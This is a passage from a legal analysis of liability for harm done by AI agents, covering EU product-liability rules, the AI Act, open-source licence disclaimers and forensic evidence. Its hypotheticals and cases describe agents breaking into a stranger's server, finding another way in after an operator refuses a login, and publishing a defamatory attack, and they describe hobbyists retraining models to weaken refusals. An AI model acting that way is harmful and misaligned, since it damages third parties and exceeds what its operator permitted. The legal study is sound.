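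The modification must also be substantial. Article 4(18) applies the threshold in product safety law where there is one. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Weakening a model's refusals increases the risk. But a developer that studied the effect of retraining before release may have foreseen the change in its risk assessment, in which case the modification would not be substantial. The General Product Safety Regulation, one of the laws that may supply the threshold, also excludes changes that consumers make to a product for their own use.

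The third condition, that the change happened outside the manufacturer's control, could be the most disputed for open-weight models. A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, and many open licences expressly permit modification. A literal reading would make the developer responsible for whatever strangers do to its model. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) point towards a narrower reading, in which a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage concerns components, and an express licence is stronger evidence of consent than a failure to prohibit, so a court could decide either way. A sensible compromise would be to require consent to the kind of change that caused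 the harm.

A modifier's one further defence is to prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who added an email connector to an unaltered model could use this defence if the fault lay in the model, but a person who retrained the model could hardly do so, because retraining can affect behaviour with no obvious connection to the training examples.

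The original developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. But if the model was already defective, Article 13(1) does not allow a court to reduce the developer's liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. A private hobbyist seems to count as a third party, so a commercial developer could have to compensate an injured person for the whole loss even if the hobbyist's retraining was the larger cause. The Directive does not cover free software supplied non-commercially, so many volunteer developers would not be liable under it.

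### Who may claim, and from when

Only individuals, or those who have taken over an individual's rights, such as insurers, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. Financial loss and invasions of privacy do not qualify on their own. Scott Shambaugh would therefore have no claim under the Directive over the blog post, unless it had caused him medically recognised psychological harm.

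Suppose the hobbyist's agent had also wiped a customer's family photographs from the firm's server. The customer could claim the cost of recovering them if the product was defective and a commercial manufacturer was responsible. If the customer had a free backup, there might be no financial loss to compensate. A self-employed photographer could claim for a laptop the agent ruined if she also used it privately, but not for her clients' pictures.

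The new rules apply to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which a correction published in May 2026 changed to "after 8 December". Models released earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, so a business that retrains an older model and supplies it in January 2027 should expect the new rules to apply to its version.

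One private person normally cannot rely on a directive against another until national legislation implements it, and many countries are late. When Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 member states in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. Where legislation is late, courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

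The Directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force. But according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, Northern Ireland has to implement the new rules by the same date as the member states.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act also makes some modifiers responsible for meeting regulatory requirements, though this rule does not determine who must compensate a victim. Under Article 25, a person becomes the "provider" of a high-risk AI system by putting their own name on one already on the market, substantially modifying one that remains high-risk, or changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but must still cooperate with the new provider unless it had clearly said that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk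 one.

High-risk status depends mostly on what a system is for. A recruiter who turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would probably become a provider under Article 25. A hobbyist who weakened a model's refusals probably would not, even though the hobbyist's agent is more likely to damage a stranger's computers, because weakening refusals does not give the model a listed high-risk purpose.

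Article 2(10) also exempts individuals from the obligations of deployers, the Act's term for people who use AI systems, when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. The exemption does not mention providers, who can include people who build a system and put it into service for their own use. A hobbyist who built a high-risk system at home might therefore have a provider's duties, although few hobbyists have any reason to build one.

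General-purpose models, such as the open-weight model the hobbyist downloaded, have separate rules. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training the same model takes roughly the same computing power per token, the fragment of text that models process. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the hobbyist would therefore have to retrain it on more than 5 trillion. A set of examples for weakening the model's refusals might contain 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that threshold.

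The guideline is a reasonable way to decide who should write a model's technical documentation, and a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. It would be a very poor test of who should pay for harm, because removing a safeguard takes little computing power. The guideline does not bind courts, so a judge could still find that a much smaller change was careless.

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses. An Axios article written after the gym incident in August described the rules as still to come.

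None of these provisions gives an injured person a right to damages. Authorities enforce the Act with fines and orders. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. The Act can still help a claimant indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

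| Rule | Who becomes responsible | Can a victim claim damages under it? |
|---|---|---|
| American substantial modification defence | Nobody new: it only relieves the original maker | No, the victim needs a separate claim against the modifier, usually in negligence |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 8(2) | Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies or uses it commercially | Yes, if the victim is an individual with a listed kind of damage |
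| AI Act, Article 25 | Someone who rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or makes a system high-risk | No |
| Commission's one-third guideline | Someone who uses more than a third of the original training compute | No |

For a private hobbyist in the EU, that leaves ordinary national fault law, which the Directive does not displace. Countries differ on purely financial loss. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, with no general exclusion for such loss, so the firm might recover more easily in France than in England or most American states.

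### Benavides v. Tesla

If the developer's defences fail, the developer and the hobbyist may both be liable, and a court has to divide the loss between them. In most American states, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault based on how badly it behaved and how directly its conduct led to the harm. The best recent guide is a case about a car, because no published jury verdict has divided fault for harm caused by a retrained model.

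On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and her family sued Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury valued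 the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, also disputes the finding of fault. It argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by having his foot on the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

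The verdict is evidence that a jury may hold a maker substantially responsible even when a user has behaved very badly. But McGee misused the car without altering it. In the meat grinder case, where someone had removed the guard, the manufacturer's share was only 5%. Two verdicts can't establish a range, but a developer's share would probably be smaller if the user had removed the safeguard on purpose.

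Marketing can raise the developer's share of responsibility again. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the court's pretrial opinion discussed a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A developer that advertised its agent as safe to leave alone overnight would find it harder to blame an operator who did so.

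### Who pays the hobbyist's share

If a court puts 70% of the fault on the hobbyist and 30% on the developer, and the firm's whole $200,000 loss is of a kind the law compensates, the hobbyist's share is $140,000 and the developer's is $60,000. The hobbyist has only $20,000, so someone else has to bear the remaining $120,000 of the hobbyist's share.

| Rule | Hobbyist pays | Developer pays | Firm receives |
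|---|---|---|---|
| The modification relieves the developer entirely | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Each pays only their own share | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Either can be made to pay everything | $20,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |

Lawyers call the rule in the second row several liability and the rule in the third joint and several liability. In the third row, the developer has 30% of the fault but pays 90% of the cost. It can seek reimbursement from the hobbyist, but the hobbyist has no money left.

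Where the firm sues may therefore matter more than the exact percentages. Florida uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only its own third of the compensatory damages. In Texas, a defendant generally covers the others' shares only if its own exceeds 50%, so this developer would pay $60,000. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repair costs, so the developer could owe the full amount there. English courts can also order any defendant liable for the same damage to pay all of it, and the EU's Directive makes manufacturers jointly liable to an injured individual.

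Joint liability gives the firm a strong reason to sue the developer even when the firm's case is weak. Suppose adding the developer to the lawsuit would cost $30,000. Under joint liability, a win against the developer is worth $180,000, so suing makes financial sense if the firm has a better than one-in-six chance of winning. Under several liability, the same win is worth $60,000, and the firm would need a better than even chance. The developer's share of the fault barely matters under joint liability. If the jury assigned the developer 5% of the fault, as in the meat grinder case, the developer could still have to pay $180,000. Under several liability it would owe $10,000, and the firm would do better not to sue it.

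Under several liability, the firm gains $2,000 for every percentage point of responsibility that moves from the hobbyist to the developer, because the hobbyist can't pay any more. At trial, the firm's lawyers would therefore have a reason to play down the hobbyist's carelessness and to describe the retraining as something any developer should have expected. The developer would then make most of the case against the hobbyist.

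Some states make an exception when the modifier acted deliberately. Under the Restatement's rules on dividing liability, a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong may also have to pay the wrongdoer's share. A developer who carelessly made hacking easy could then owe more if its user was a criminal than if the user was a careless hobbyist. The reasoning is that a duty to protect people against criminals would be worth little if the crime itself reduced the damages.

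Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can divide responsibility once human and machine contributions are entangled, and they prefer strict or no-fault schemes in which enterprises pay. The objection is strong where a person and an agent have worked out a plan together over many messages. It is weaker here, because the court has to compare two people, one who released a model and one who retrained it, whose main decisions happened at separate times and left separate records. In their other 2026 article, Mukherjee and Chang are more optimistic about dividing responsibility and propose graphing the causal links between developers, people who retrain models, deployers and users. A graph could help a jury see who did what, but the jury would still have to decide each party's percentage of responsibility.

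## What open-source disclaimers protect against

If the firm asks the developer to pay part of the $200,000, the developer will probably cite the software's licence. Free software licences nearly always include a disclaimer, which says that the software has no warranty and that its authors are not liable. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Such disclaimers can prevent the hobbyist from suing the developer, but they do very little to stop the firm, which never agreed to them.

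### The MIT and Apache terms

The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* ends with a paragraph in capital letters, which *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) divides into a warranty disclaimer and a limitation of liability.

The warranty disclaimer provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind". A warranty is a promise about quality, and the law reads some promises into a sale even if the seller makes none. One is merchantability, the promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. American sales law generally requires a written disclaimer of this promise to include the word "merchantability" and to be conspicuous, which helps explain why the disclaimer is in capitals. If the hobbyist's agent were useless at finding flights, the hobbyist could not claim that the developer had broken a promise.

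The broader limitation of liability provides that the authors and copyright holders are not liable for "any claim, damages or other liability", whether in contract, tort or otherwise. If careless coding left a bug in the agent software that wiped the hobbyist's own laptop, the hobbyist could sue in negligence without relying on any promise. This clause is meant to defeat that claim too.

Section 7 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) excludes warranties and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits their purpose. Under section 8, contributors are not liable to users for damages, even for negligence, unless the law requires it, as it may for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts".

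The Apache licence's express mention of negligence could matter. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), a student injured on a first parachute jump had signed a release that did not mention negligence. New York's highest court let the claim go ahead because the release did not make plain that the student was giving up claims for the school's carelessness. A developer relying on the MIT licence would have to argue that the word "tort" is plain enough.

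Apache's section 9 lets anyone who passes the software on offer a warranty, promise support or accept liability, and charge for it, but only on their own behalf. They must also protect the other contributors from any claims that result. If the hobbyist sold the retrained model to a clinic with a guarantee that it would never leak records, and the clinic sued the original developer over that guarantee, the hobbyist would have to cover the developer's losses. The hobbyist in the example gave no guarantee, so section 9 does not make them reimburse the developer for the break-in.

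These terms can also benefit people who modify a model. A hobbyist who publishes a retrained model under the MIT licence becomes one of its authors, so the next person to download it will have the same difficulty suing the hobbyist.

### The firm never accepted the licence

A contract cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. The firm did not download the model or use the agent software, so neither licence prevents it from suing the developer. Apache's disclaimer applies to "You", defined as a person or organisation using the permissions in the licence. The MIT licence's disclaimer is broader, covering "any claim", but it doesn't bind non-parties either.

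For the same reason, the hobbyist cannot use the licence as a defence against the firm. A notice in the agent's emails disclaiming its operator's liability wouldn't help much, because the firm had not agreed to it before the agent broke in. Similarly, Scott Shambaugh would have lost no rights if every page of the MJ Rathbun blog had carried a disclaimer.

A disclaimer can still change who ends up paying. Suppose fault is again split 70% and 30% and either side is liable for the whole loss, but the operator has plenty of money. Whoever pays more than their share can normally recover the excess from the other. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 does not prevent contracts from excluding this right.

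| Term agreed between operator and developer | Who pays the firm | Operator's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Disclaimer covering claims for a share of the loss | Operator | $200,000 | $0 |
| Disclaimer covering claims for a share of the loss | Developer | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Operator's promise to cover the developer's losses | Either | $200,000 | $0 |

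The firm receives $200,000 in every row. The last row describes an indemnity, which neither the MIT licence nor Apache 2.0 requires from an ordinary user. The hobbyist actually has only $20,000, so even an indemnity would save the developer very little.

A disclaimer is also different from a warning. Herbosch argues that developers should tell users about an agent's limitations and risks, partly so that courts can hold informed users responsible for what they do next. An "as is" clause doesn't warn users about break-ins. A plain instruction not to leave the agent unattended with a browser would be much better evidence that the developer took care and that the hobbyist ignored good advice.

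### When the terms fail between developer and operator

Sometimes the operator has not accepted the licence either. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and the only mention of its licence terms was further down the page. A federal appeals court held that they had not agreed to those terms. Someone who installs an agent with a single copied command could make a similar argument. But the licence also gives them permission to copy the software, so denying all knowledge of it would be awkward.

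The law also limits what a valid agreement can exclude. California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city-run camp after her mother signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. A developer that shipped an update after learning that it erased users' disks would risk losing the protection of its disclaimer.

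The same court extended the rule on wilful injury in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a dispute about barbecue sauce. It held that a contract cannot even *limit* damages for wilful injury, though it can still limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. The ruling is useful general authority, but there is little law on AI licences themselves. No reported decision up to early December 2026 appears to have tested an MIT or Apache disclaimer in a claim over harm done by an AI agent.

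Under the 1998 restatement of product liability law, a commercial seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to block or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for physical injury, even if the injured person bought the product and accepted the terms. This rule would seldom affect volunteers, because product liability law mostly excludes them.

In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. They can exclude liability for other loss caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable. The Act covers notices as well as contracts, so it applies even if an open-source licence is merely a notice. But it covers only liability arising from business activity, so it does not restrict disclaimers by someone who writes a plugin at home for fun. In assessing reasonableness, a court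 would probably also be more sympathetic to a company that charged nothing than to one that charged $10,000 a year.

The Consumer Rights Act has protected consumers separately since 2015. Under this Act too, a business cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and its other terms must be fair. If it supplies software under a contract and carelessly damages a consumer's device or files, the consumer may be entitled to a repair or compensation, even if the software was free. The hobbyist could therefore have a claim over the wiped laptop, provided the developer was a business and the two had a contract.

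The European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive sets a similar fairness test for businesses' standard terms with consumers. German law goes further and does not let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence. This may make little difference to developers of free software, because many German lawyers treat it as a gift, and a donor is generally liable only for intent or gross negligence anyway.

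### The Product Liability Directive's exemption for free software

Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive forbids using a contract to limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, even one who accepted the licence. If a company supplies an agent under Apache 2.0 and a defect destroys a private user's family photographs, section 8 of the licence does not protect the company. Courts consider warnings when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect, but the recitals state that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

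The Directive does let businesses agree between themselves who bears the loss. Suppose a small company makes an email plugin, and a larger one builds it into a commercial agent. If the larger company has waived by contract its right to recover from the plugin's maker, it must bear the cost of compensating anyone harmed by a defect in the plugin. This waiver is available only when the plugin's maker is a small or very small enterprise. An MIT licence might not be enough, because it does not mention a waiver, so a small company would be wise to ask for an express clause.

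The European Union's Directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. Under its recitals, whether the supply is commercial depends mainly on what the supplier gets in return. A volunteer who publishes a calendar plugin on a public repository, without charging or collecting anything, is exempt. The Directive does cover a company that gives away the same plugin but takes users' contact lists for advertising, because the company is supplying software in exchange for personal data. If a manufacturer builds the volunteer's plugin into a commercial agent, the manufacturer can be liable for the plugin's defects, but the volunteer remains exempt.

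A company that publishes model weights free of charge but earns its money from a hosted version is harder to classify. heise's *Software providers beware* reports continuing debate over the scope of the exemption and of a similar one in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The recitals to that Act treat an intention to make money from other services as a sign of commercial activity. By that reasoning, a company that releases weights to attract paying customers would be acting commercially, while a university that publishes a research model usually would not. Courts do not have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act when they interpret the Directive, but it would be odd for them to treat the same release as commercial under one law and not the other.

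### Licences that restrict use

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use a model for any purpose. Other developers allow modification but forbid particular uses. For example, Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans creating malware and intentionally removing safety measures, which would cover what the hobbyist did. Users also promise to indemnify Meta against other people's claims arising from their use of the model, but courts are often reluctant to apply a general promise like this to losses caused by the protected party's own carelessness.

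The Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are a family of licences that ban certain uses. BigScience, an international research project, used one for its BLOOM language model in 2022. Among other things, that licence bans using the model to break the law or to defame or harass people. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. If an agent running on such a model published an attack like MJ Rathbun's, its operator might well be in breach of the licence. But Shambaugh could not easily sue over that breach, because the operator's agreement would be with the developer.

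A breach of the licence helps the developer most in its own dispute with the modifier. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of a free licence may be infringing copyright. The developer could then seek a court order as well as damages. But it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process sets their values rather than a person. If it does not, the restrictions depend on contract, and they may not bind someone who downloads a copy from a third party without agreeing to any terms.

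The hobbyist's breach gives the developer some support against the firm. It shows that the developer did not consent to weakening the model's refusals, which could matter under the modification rules in North Carolina and in the EU's Directive. It is also weak evidence that the developer took care, because a ban takes almost no effort to write, and a developer that knows thousands of people ignore it can hardly claim to have made the model safe.

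The firm could also use the breach against the hobbyist. Breaking a private licence is not automatically negligent, but courts sometimes treat a manufacturer's instructions as evidence of what care requires. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), Minnesota's highest court held that if medical experts linked a doctor's departure from a drug maker's recommendations to the patient's injury, the departure could establish negligence unless the doctor justified it. The comparison works best if the developer explained why removing the safeguards was dangerous, as drug makers explain the dangers of an overdose. An unexplained ban deep in a licence is weaker evidence, especially if the hobbyist never opened it. A record that the hobbyist had to accept the terms before downloading would help the firm.

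Whether breaching a license restriction is evidence of carelessness also depends largely on the restriction's purpose. Liquid AI's *LFM License* is based on Apache 2.0 but makes its permissions conditional on staying within a commercial-use limit, which also applies to modified versions. An operator who exceeded that limit would be answerable to Liquid AI, but the breach would not be evidence of carelessness towards strangers.

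In the EU, a volunteer who chose a RAIL licence to prevent harm might lose the Directive's exemption for free and open-source software. The recitals describe such software as software that anyone is free to run, copy, study and change, and a model that people may not use for certain purposes arguably falls outside that description. The volunteer would still have a second defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and both acts require commercial activity.

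### Tulip Trading v van der Laan

The leading English case on whether open-source developers owe duties to people with whom they have no contract ended without an answer. The claimant, Tulip Trading, was a Seychelles company associated with Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to have invented bitcoin. Tulip said hackers had taken the private keys, or secret codes, needed to transfer bitcoin worth about $4 billion. It sued the developers of four bitcoin networks and asked the court to order them to write a software patch that would restore its control of the coins. Tulip argued that the developers owed it a duty of care and fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like a trustee's.

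The developers lived abroad, so Tulip first had to show that there was a serious issue to be tried. Falk (2022) held in the High Court, in *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association & Ors*, that there was none. The negligence claim was for purely financial loss, and Tulip had no special relationship with the developers. The developers had not taken part in the alleged hack or increased the risk of it, and Tulip was complaining that they had failed to help. If they owed Tulip a duty, they might owe one to everybody who lost a private key. But Falk thought it might be arguable that when developers do change software, they must take reasonable care not to harm its users, for example by introducing a malicious bug.

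Some of the developers also relied on the MIT licence, arguing that its disclaimer showed they had assumed no responsibility for Tulip's coins. Falk accepted that the disclaimer was relevant to whether a duty existed, but would not have found its effect clear enough to decide the case without a trial. A disclaimer cannot remove a duty that the law imposes regardless of anyone's promises, such as the duty not to carelessly injure people. But it might matter to an outsider whose claim depends on the defendant having taken on responsibility, because a public refusal is some evidence that the defendant had not. The firm in the hobbyist case would struggle to establish that kind of duty even without a disclaimer, since it had never dealt with the developer.

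In February 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and let the case continue. In *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*, Birss (2023) thought Tulip had a realistic argument, and the other two judges agreed. Tulip argued that the developers controlled the official code on GitHub and decided which changes to accept, so an owner who found a bug and wrote a fix could do nothing without them. Owners had therefore arguably entrusted their property to the developers. The developers replied that they were a large, shifting group without that power, and that the people running the networks could refuse an unwelcome update. A court could resolve that disagreement only at trial.

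Birss stressed that the court had not found that a fiduciary duty existed. The court also did not examine the negligence claim separately. Tulip had argued that the negligence claim depended on the fiduciary claim, so both went forward together.

The Tulip case never went to trial. Tulip served notice on 16 April 2024 that it was dropping the case, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). By then, the High Court had found in separate proceedings that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. Freshfields' *Self proclaimed creator of bitcoin found to have lied by English court* says lawyers had closely followed the Tulip case, which had been on its way back to the High Court for a full trial.

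Tulip's argument about control would be hard to use against a developer that had published a model's weights and could no longer change anyone's copy. It fits better where a few maintainers send updates to thousands of running agents and ignore a serious flaw that only they can fix in the official version. Even then, users who had trusted the maintainers with their accounts and files would have the best claim. The firm's claim would be weaker because it had entrusted nothing to anyone.

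Unlike Tulip, the firm can argue that the developer helped create the danger by releasing a model that could break into computers and whose refusals were easy to weaken. Falk stressed that the bitcoin developers had done nothing to create or increase a risk. The firm would therefore do better with an ordinary negligence claim about the release than with Tulip's theory of loyalty, though it would still have to overcome the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

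## Whether the operator can be found and their state of mind proved

The firm can't sue the hobbyist until it knows who they are. The morning after the break-in, it may have only a list of login times, an internet address and the email account the agent used. Once it has a name, it still has to prove that the hobbyist was careless, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the hobbyist knew or intended. Running the model at home makes the hobbyist's state of mind much harder to prove. It does less to hide their identity, because the agent still needs accounts with other companies to do most things.

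### From an account name to a person

In the United States, the firm can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to let it subpoena the companies that have the account holder's details. Courts are more careful when the defendant is an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements they objected to, and produce evidence for each part of their claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the right to speak anonymously. This could delay someone whom an agent had defamed, but it should affect the firm little because the firm is suing over a server break-in, which is not speech.

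English courts can order a company to disclose information about a suspected wrong. This is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1973 case in which the House of Lords made customs officials name the importers of a patented chemical. The applicant must show that someone has arguably committed a wrong, that the company holding the information became mixed up in it (even innocently), and that they need the information to take action. The applicant normally pays the company's costs.

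One court order is rarely enough, because the email provider may have only a false name and the internet addresses from which someone signed in. The firm then needs another order against the internet provider, which may already have deleted its records. If the records still exist, they show only who pays for the connection. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced illegal downloads to a connection at an adult foster care home. The Ninth Circuit held that paying for a connection that several people could use was not enough to support a claim.

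Payment records are usually better evidence of identity, because banks must check who their customers are. The hobbyist's agent had a means of payment, so any purchase it made could lead to a real name.

The US Stored Communications Act lets email providers give private claimants an account holder's details but generally not the contents of messages, so the firm would have to get the emails from the hobbyist. Police can get the contents of messages with a warrant, and can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they apply for one. An early report to the police may therefore save evidence that the firm would otherwise lose.

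Sometimes the operator cannot be found. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), a hit-and-run driver injured Bianca Cameron. The police traced the car's registered keeper, who had not been driving and refused to name the driver. The UK Supreme Court held that Cameron could not sue the unknown driver, because nobody could notify the driver of the case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a scenario in which the user is unknown and prosecutors face a similar obstacle.

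### When the operator is abroad

According to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the evidence that AI systems leave behind, the location of a record determines which country's legal process applies. This can help a victim identify the operator, because many large platforms are American and a US federal court can order a company in its district to hand over evidence for a foreign case. An English victim could therefore use an American court to get account details from GitHub. Since 2022, English courts have also been able to let claimants serve requests for a wrongdoer's identity on companies abroad, although a foreign company may ignore them.

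Identifying the operator may still achieve little, because the victim needs a judgment that a court will enforce where the operator has assets. American courts will not enforce an English libel judgment unless English law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the operator would have lost under American law too. In the hobbyist case, few firms would pay lawyers in two countries to pursue someone who has $20,000.

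### Hosted and local models

The provider of a hosted model has the operator's account details, usually a payment record and, for a time, the messages the agent exchanged with the model. Staeves and colleagues note that usage and billing logs may be the only evidence when investigators cannot access the model. These records are harder for the operator to alter, but they can be incomplete, as when the MJ Rathbun operator switched between providers.

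If the hobbyist runs the model at home, no provider has a copy of those messages, so investigators depend on what remains on the hobbyist's computer. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested what remains by giving the same ten prompts to three popular programs for running models, on both Windows and Linux, and then searching the disks.

LM Studio, which has a graphical chat window, left every prompt and answer on the disk. Ollama's history file contained every prompt the user typed, but no answers and nothing other programs sent to the model. llama.cpp did not save prompts typed in its interactive mode to the disk, although they might remain in the computer's memory while the program was running.

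Ollama's gap matters because agent software is one of those other programs, but such software often keeps its own records, which can help investigators. Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program may indicate awareness of forensic methods. This seems weak evidence, since many people choose llama.cpp because it runs well on ordinary computers.

The firm also has to get access to the computer. In a civil case, the court can order the hobbyist to produce relevant files. If there is a real risk that a defendant will destroy evidence, an English court can let the claimant's representatives search the premises and copy the evidence. Police can seize the computer with a warrant, but encryption may stop them from reading its files. American courts disagree about whether the state can force a suspect to reveal a password. In the United Kingdom, refusing a valid demand for a password is punishable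 by up to two years in prison, or longer in some serious cases.

### Records of what the operator knew

For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Gruber and Hilgert installed the AI agent OpenClaw on a test computer and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. They found most of the evidence in one hidden folder, including the agent's instructions and settings, timestamped conversations, scheduled tasks, and each command the agent ran, with its result. Messages sent through Telegram also included the sender's name and account number, which could help show who gave an instruction.

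The same kinds of record could help either side in the hobbyist case.

| Record | How it could hurt the hobbyist | How it could help the hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | They tell the agent to do whatever it takes | They forbid it to enter other people's systems |
| Settings and dated backups | The hobbyist removed a login check shortly before the break-in | The check was in place throughout |
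| Warnings and approval requests | The hobbyist dismissed a warning or approved the login | The hobbyist refused, and the agent found another way in |
| Chat history | The agent reported probing a server, and the hobbyist told it to continue | The hobbyist told it to stop as soon as it reported the probe |
| Retraining examples | They teach the model to help with hacking | They only teach it to write violent fiction |

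The examples used to retrain a model may be better evidence of purpose than the model itself. Staeves and colleagues explain that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether someone introduced a trait deliberately or it emerged by accident.

The instruction files also need careful reading, because the agent can rewrite them. OpenClaw's transcripts record changes the agent makes with its file tools, but not changes a person makes in a text editor. If the transcripts are complete, a line with no matching edit by the agent probably came from another source, most likely the operator.

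A record on the hobbyist's disk does not prove that the hobbyist saw it. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, without the agent's reasoning or the details of its commands. If the agent's earlier probe of a stranger's server appeared only in a transcript that nobody opened, the prosecution may be able to prove only negligence, which could decide a criminal case.

### Preserving and deleting evidence

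In US federal courts, people must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once they should expect a lawsuit. An email from the firm accusing the hobbyist of the break-in would probably trigger this duty. If the hobbyist then carelessly lost records that nobody could replace, the court could take steps to repair any harm to the firm's case. If the hobbyist destroyed them to keep them from the firm, the court could tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the hobbyist, or give judgment for the firm.

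Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the longest term for a first offence under the hacking provisions discussed earlier. A hobbyist who committed no crime by running the agent could therefore commit a serious one by wiping the disk to obstruct an investigation. English courts can draw inferences against someone who destroys evidence, and deliberate destruction can amount to perverting the course of justice.

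An operator can lose evidence without deleting anything. When OpenClaw starts up, it removes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, and a running agent may keep changing its memory files. An operator who learns of a claim should therefore stop the agent and restart it only after copying the disk.

Deleting a conversation may also leave traces. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. Commands that appear in the logs but not in the transcript can indicate that someone tampered with the transcript.

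### Instructed, manipulated or acting alone

Even good records may not show why the agent broke in. Staeves and colleagues think investigators can use existing methods to establish what an agent did, but need new ones to link its actions to what the user typed.

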